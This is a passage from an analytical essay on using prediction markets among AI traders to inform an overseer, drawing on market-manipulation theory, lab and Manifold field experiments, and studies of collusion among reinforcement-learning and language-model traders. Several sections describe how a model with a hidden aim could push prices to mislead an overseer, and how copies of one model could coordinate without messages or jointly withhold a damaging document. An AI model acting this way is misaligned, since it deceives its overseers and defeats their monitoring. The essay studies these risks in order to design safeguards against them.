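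Suppose the company's data imply that the chance of a severe season is either 0.6 or 0.4, and b is 100. A company that believes the chance is 0.4 but moves the price to 0.6 loses 8.1 dollars in expectation. If convincing the second trader that its data imply 0.6 is worth more than that, a company with the 0.4 data would trade as if it had the 0.6 data, so honest trading cannot be an equilibrium.

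The second trader may still be able to tell a company with mild data from one with alarming data. Suppose being believed is worth 20 dollars. Moving the price to 0.71 would cost a company with mild data 20.7 dollars, which is more than it would gain, but would cost a company with alarming data only 2.8 dollars. A company with alarming data can therefore prove that they are alarming by exaggerating them. The second trader recognizes the exaggeration and moves the price to what both pieces of information justify.

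Chen and colleagues prove that such revealing equilibria exist under a condition that compares how far each type of company would be willing to exaggerate. Other equilibria, in which some of the information is lost, always exist too. If the second trader isn't sure whether the company has an outside interest, and that interest would be large, no equilibrium reveals everything. An overseer who only suspects that a model has a hidden aim is in much the same position as the second trader.

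None of these costs deters the trader in Hubinger's procedure. The trader earns 0.3 by pushing the price from 0.5 to 0.8, whereas an LMSR trader would expect to lose money on the same move.

### Judge time as the scarce resource

In model training, the payoffs are only numbers, so a developer who multiplies every reward by ten spends no more money and mostly changes how strongly each result adjusts the model. The models answer whatever prompt they receive, so the developer doesn't need to subsidise them to take part. Settlement does cost money, mainly for the judge's time when the judge is a person.

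Suppose a developer has N questions, settles a random share f of them, and the judge needs t hours for each. Let σ be the standard deviation of the payoff difference between two ways of reporting. Then

judge's time = f × N × t

standard error of the average difference = σ / √(f × N)

Settling all 100,000 questions at half an hour each takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The table shows what the developer loses by settling fewer questions. It uses the earlier example of a trader who believes the probability is 0.8, with b set to 100. Reporting 0.82 instead costs this trader 13 cents per question on average, and reporting 0.95 about 14 dollars.

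| Share settled | Judge's hours | Standard error for the 13-cent difference | Standard error for the 14-dollar difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| 10% | 5,000 | $0.05 | $0.62 |
| 1% | 500 | $0.16 | $1.97 |
| 0.1% | 50 | $0.52 | $6.23 |

Settling 1 per cent of the questions saves 99 per cent of the judge's time but makes the standard error ten times as large. This sample is enough to detect the large exaggeration easily, but not the small one. Even 100 verdicts would usually be enough to show that 0.95 scores worse than 0.80.

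For training, 1,000 verdicts are worth about the same whether the developer asked 1,000 similar questions or 100,000, because the market maker learns only from settled questions. Asking more questions helps only as random audits do, by giving the model a reason to be honest on every question. This benefit matters mainly for a model that responds to incentives while people are using it.

Random settlement is also poor at finding rare failures. If one question in 1,000 gives the trader an incentive to use a trick that fools the market maker, a set of 100,000 questions contains about 100 such questions, but a random 1 per cent of the set has a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

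In Hubinger's procedure, the trader's reward comes from the market maker's prices, so a developer can also train the trader on unsettled questions. If the judge settles one question in 100 and the trader learns from all of them, the trader gets 100 chances to discover what moves the price for every verdict that teaches the market maker to ignore a trick. A developer who has the judge settle few questions should therefore limit the trader's training too, but nobody has tested what ratio of training questions to verdicts would be safe.

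### Can a manipulator make prices more accurate?

Robin Hanson has long argued that markets resist manipulation. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, add a manipulator to a standard model of a financial market. The manipulator wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders are unsure of. On average, the target then has no effect on the price. More uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate, because informed traders can earn more.

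The LMSR example shows how this could happen. Suppose the price is 0.5 and a trader could learn the answer for certain by spending 80 dollars on research. The trader would earn only 69.3 dollars from knowing the answer, so they leave the price alone. Then a manipulator pushes it to 0.8. If the trader knows that the push contains no information, the expected reward for finding the answer rises by the manipulator's expected loss of 22.3 dollars, to 91.6 dollars. The research is now worth doing, and the price ends at the correct value instead of staying at 0.5.

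The push has the opposite effect if the trader mistakes it for information. A trader who accepts 0.8 as the right probability expects to earn only 50 dollars by finding out the answer. Spending 60 dollars on research, which was worthwhile before the push, no longer is, so the price stays at 0.8.

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a particular trade can move the price if others suspect that the trader knows something, but that averaged over everything the trader might want or know, the possibility of manipulation attracts more research and makes prices more accurate. He adds that this is no absolute guarantee, because the theory makes assumptions and the experiments don't cover every case. The argument also requires traders who can do the research and don't share the manipulator's aims.

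### Laboratory markets

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), as described by Chen and colleagues, tested this idea in a laboratory. Participants had different information about an asset's value and posted offers to buy and sell it. In some markets, half of them also earned more when the median price was higher. These participants tried to raise the price, but prices were no less accurate, because the others accepted trades at lower prices to counteract them. Everybody knew that there were manipulators, though not who they were, whereas an overseer may not know that there are any.

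*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) studied a situation closer to the overseer's. Observers with no information of their own forecast an asset's value from its market price. Prices reflected only part of what the traders knew but still improved the observers' forecasts. Traders who had a stake in those forecasts tried to manipulate the price, but the researchers found no evidence that this made the forecasts less accurate. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an effect on accuracy.

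*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) studied managers who could base decisions on market prices. When the market contained manipulators, the managers underused the information in its prices. Suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating. A supervisor who distrusts an honest AI market would likewise lose some of the information in its prices.

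### A field experiment on 817 markets

The best evidence from a working platform is less favourable to Hanson's view. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) distorted prices on Manifold, where users trade in the platform's own currency. At the time, users could turn their winnings into charitable donations but not into cash. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought No in another until it fell by 5, and left the third alone.

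The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the Yes and No groups. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. The 60-day estimate is the least precise, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly 3 to 8 points, is clearly above zero. In an earlier field experiment at racetracks, Colin Camerer found that the effect of large bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that bettors there may have agreed more closely on what each horse's price should be, and note that Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes.

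Markets with more trading in the 24 hours before the manipulation reversed about half of the price change within a week, compared with a fifth in the others. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, reversed 47 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the rest, although this difference could more easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't assign these features at random, so other differences between the markets may explain the pattern.

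Their model offers one reason prices recover only partly. In a simulation with 11 traders who hold fixed and widely different opinions, trading undoes about 40 per cent of a push to the price. Traders undo less of it the more they treat the price as evidence, and none of it if they fully adopt the price as their own belief. A second site with its own estimate may help because traders can learn from that estimate as well as from the price.

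The effects of manipulation also persisted in markets with real money. In a follow-up on 110 markets whose currency could be converted into dollars, the researchers moved prices by 4 points in either direction. On each of the six days for which they had complete data, prices were still higher in the markets where they had bet on Yes than in those where they had bet on No, though the gap narrowed considerably.

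These results are compatible with the laboratory findings. A push of 5 points looks plausible, costs little and leaves little profit for anyone who corrects it (50 cents in the LMSR example). Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a much larger push would look less credible and might not last, but they didn't test one. They also made only one bet per market, and a determined manipulator could keep betting.

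The effect on average accuracy was small. An error of 2.8 points, half the gap after 60 days, adds less than 0.001 to the Brier penalty if prices are otherwise calibrated. An error of that size could still change an overseer's decision when the price is close to the threshold for blocking an action.

### Many copies of one model

The busier Manifold markets presumably recovered faster because they had more people who disagreed with the distorted price. A developer can easily fill a market with thousands of AI traders, but that does not ensure that some will disagree with a distorted price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, but that agents running the same model may make the same errors.

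Suppose N traders make equally noisy estimates and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. The lowest correlation between the three companies' models that settled Kalshi questions was 0.53. If the same figure applied to the estimates of 1,000 copies, they would be worth fewer than two independent traders. Copies with the same evidence might be worth even less.

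Shared errors also remove the incentive to correct the price. If every copy wrongly believes that the probability is 0.8, each expects to lose 19.3 dollars by moving the price from 0.8 to the correct 0.5, even though the trade would be profitable on average. The market would look deep, with many traders and large sums at stake, but nobody would correct the price.

Copies of a model could also share an aim. Suppose each copy gains 1 dollar outside the market if the price is 0.8 when the overseer looks at it. Moving the price there costs 22.3 dollars, so a copy acting for itself would not do it, but 23 copies would gain 23 dollars between them. If one copy pushes the price up, any other could still earn 22.3 dollars by pushing it back, though it would lose its own 1 dollar. A copy that considers only the effects of its own action would push the price back, but one that expects the others to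 choose as it does might leave the price alone, because if they all corrected such prices, none would receive the outside dollar. The copies could coordinate in this way without exchanging messages. Hubinger wanted to exclude this kind of non-causal reasoning from his myopic models.

### Collusion among trained traders

Recent experiments show that trading programs can reach collusive outcomes without any agreement. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* summarises work from 2025 in which traders trained by reinforcement learning earned more than competition should allow by reacting too weakly to their information. This happened either because they learned to punish rivals who traded more aggressively or because they all acquired the same bias during training, which can arise even where punishment would not work.

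Most studies of this kind look only at prices or profits, which can't show whether traders punish a rival that stops cooperating. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* tests for punishment directly. The researchers copy a running market, force one trader in the copy to stop cooperating for one period, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and in the original. Random events are the same in both, as far as the software allows, so any difference comes from the forced move.

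In one model, two traders know an asset's value and hide their orders among random ones. The more strongly they act on what they know, the more the total order reveals about the value. In competition, each trader orders 0.71 units for every unit of value. In a cartel that maximises joint profit, each orders 0.53 units, and together they earn an eighth more. An observer who predicts the value from the total order could explain 67 per cent of its variation under competition, but only 53 per cent under the cartel. For a supervisor, this loss of information would matter more than the extra profit.

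In one version of this market, two copies of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained together, earned as much as a cartel. When the researchers forced one copy to trade more, the other did not react. Both copies had learned to order an amount equal to the value stated in their prompt. The random orders in that version were twice as large, so ordering one unit per unit of value was close to what a cartel would do. With the smaller random orders, the same habit would have been more aggressive than competitive trading. A model trained to maximize only its current-period payoff learned the same habit. Myopia can therefore remove the motive to punish a rival and still leave copies with a shared habit that looks like collusion. However, a model with 1.7 billion parameters stayed closer to competitive trading, and GPT-5.5, prompted but not trained for the task, traded almost exactly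 at the competitive level.

Having more agents, or more varied ones, seems to make coordination harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models set prices as competing sellers. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11 per cent above it with four and 3 per cent above it with five. When a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, prices were 10 per cent above the competitive level. Varying model size helped less, and prices were still 21 per cent above that level when a model with 32 billion parameters was paired with one with 14 billion. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning program prevented lasting coordination because the program couldn't interpret the language model's cooperative pricing.

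Adding sellers weakens a cartel because each has more to gain by undercutting the rest, but adding copies of a model that share a false belief gives none of them a similar reason to trade against the others. A developer who wants wrong prices to be corrected therefore needs traders with different evidence or different training, including at least some with no stake in the price.

None of these studies tests an oversight scheme. They measure prices, profits and harm to customers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), for example, focuses on sellers because collusion among them would hurt buyers. The traders in these studies have no judge to persuade and no facts to disclose in words. But a developer could adapt the copying method to Hubinger's procedure, or to a market among several AI advisers. The developer would copy an exchange in which every adviser has kept quiet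 about a damaging document, force one to reveal it, and see whether the others confirm it, ignore it or try to discredit it.
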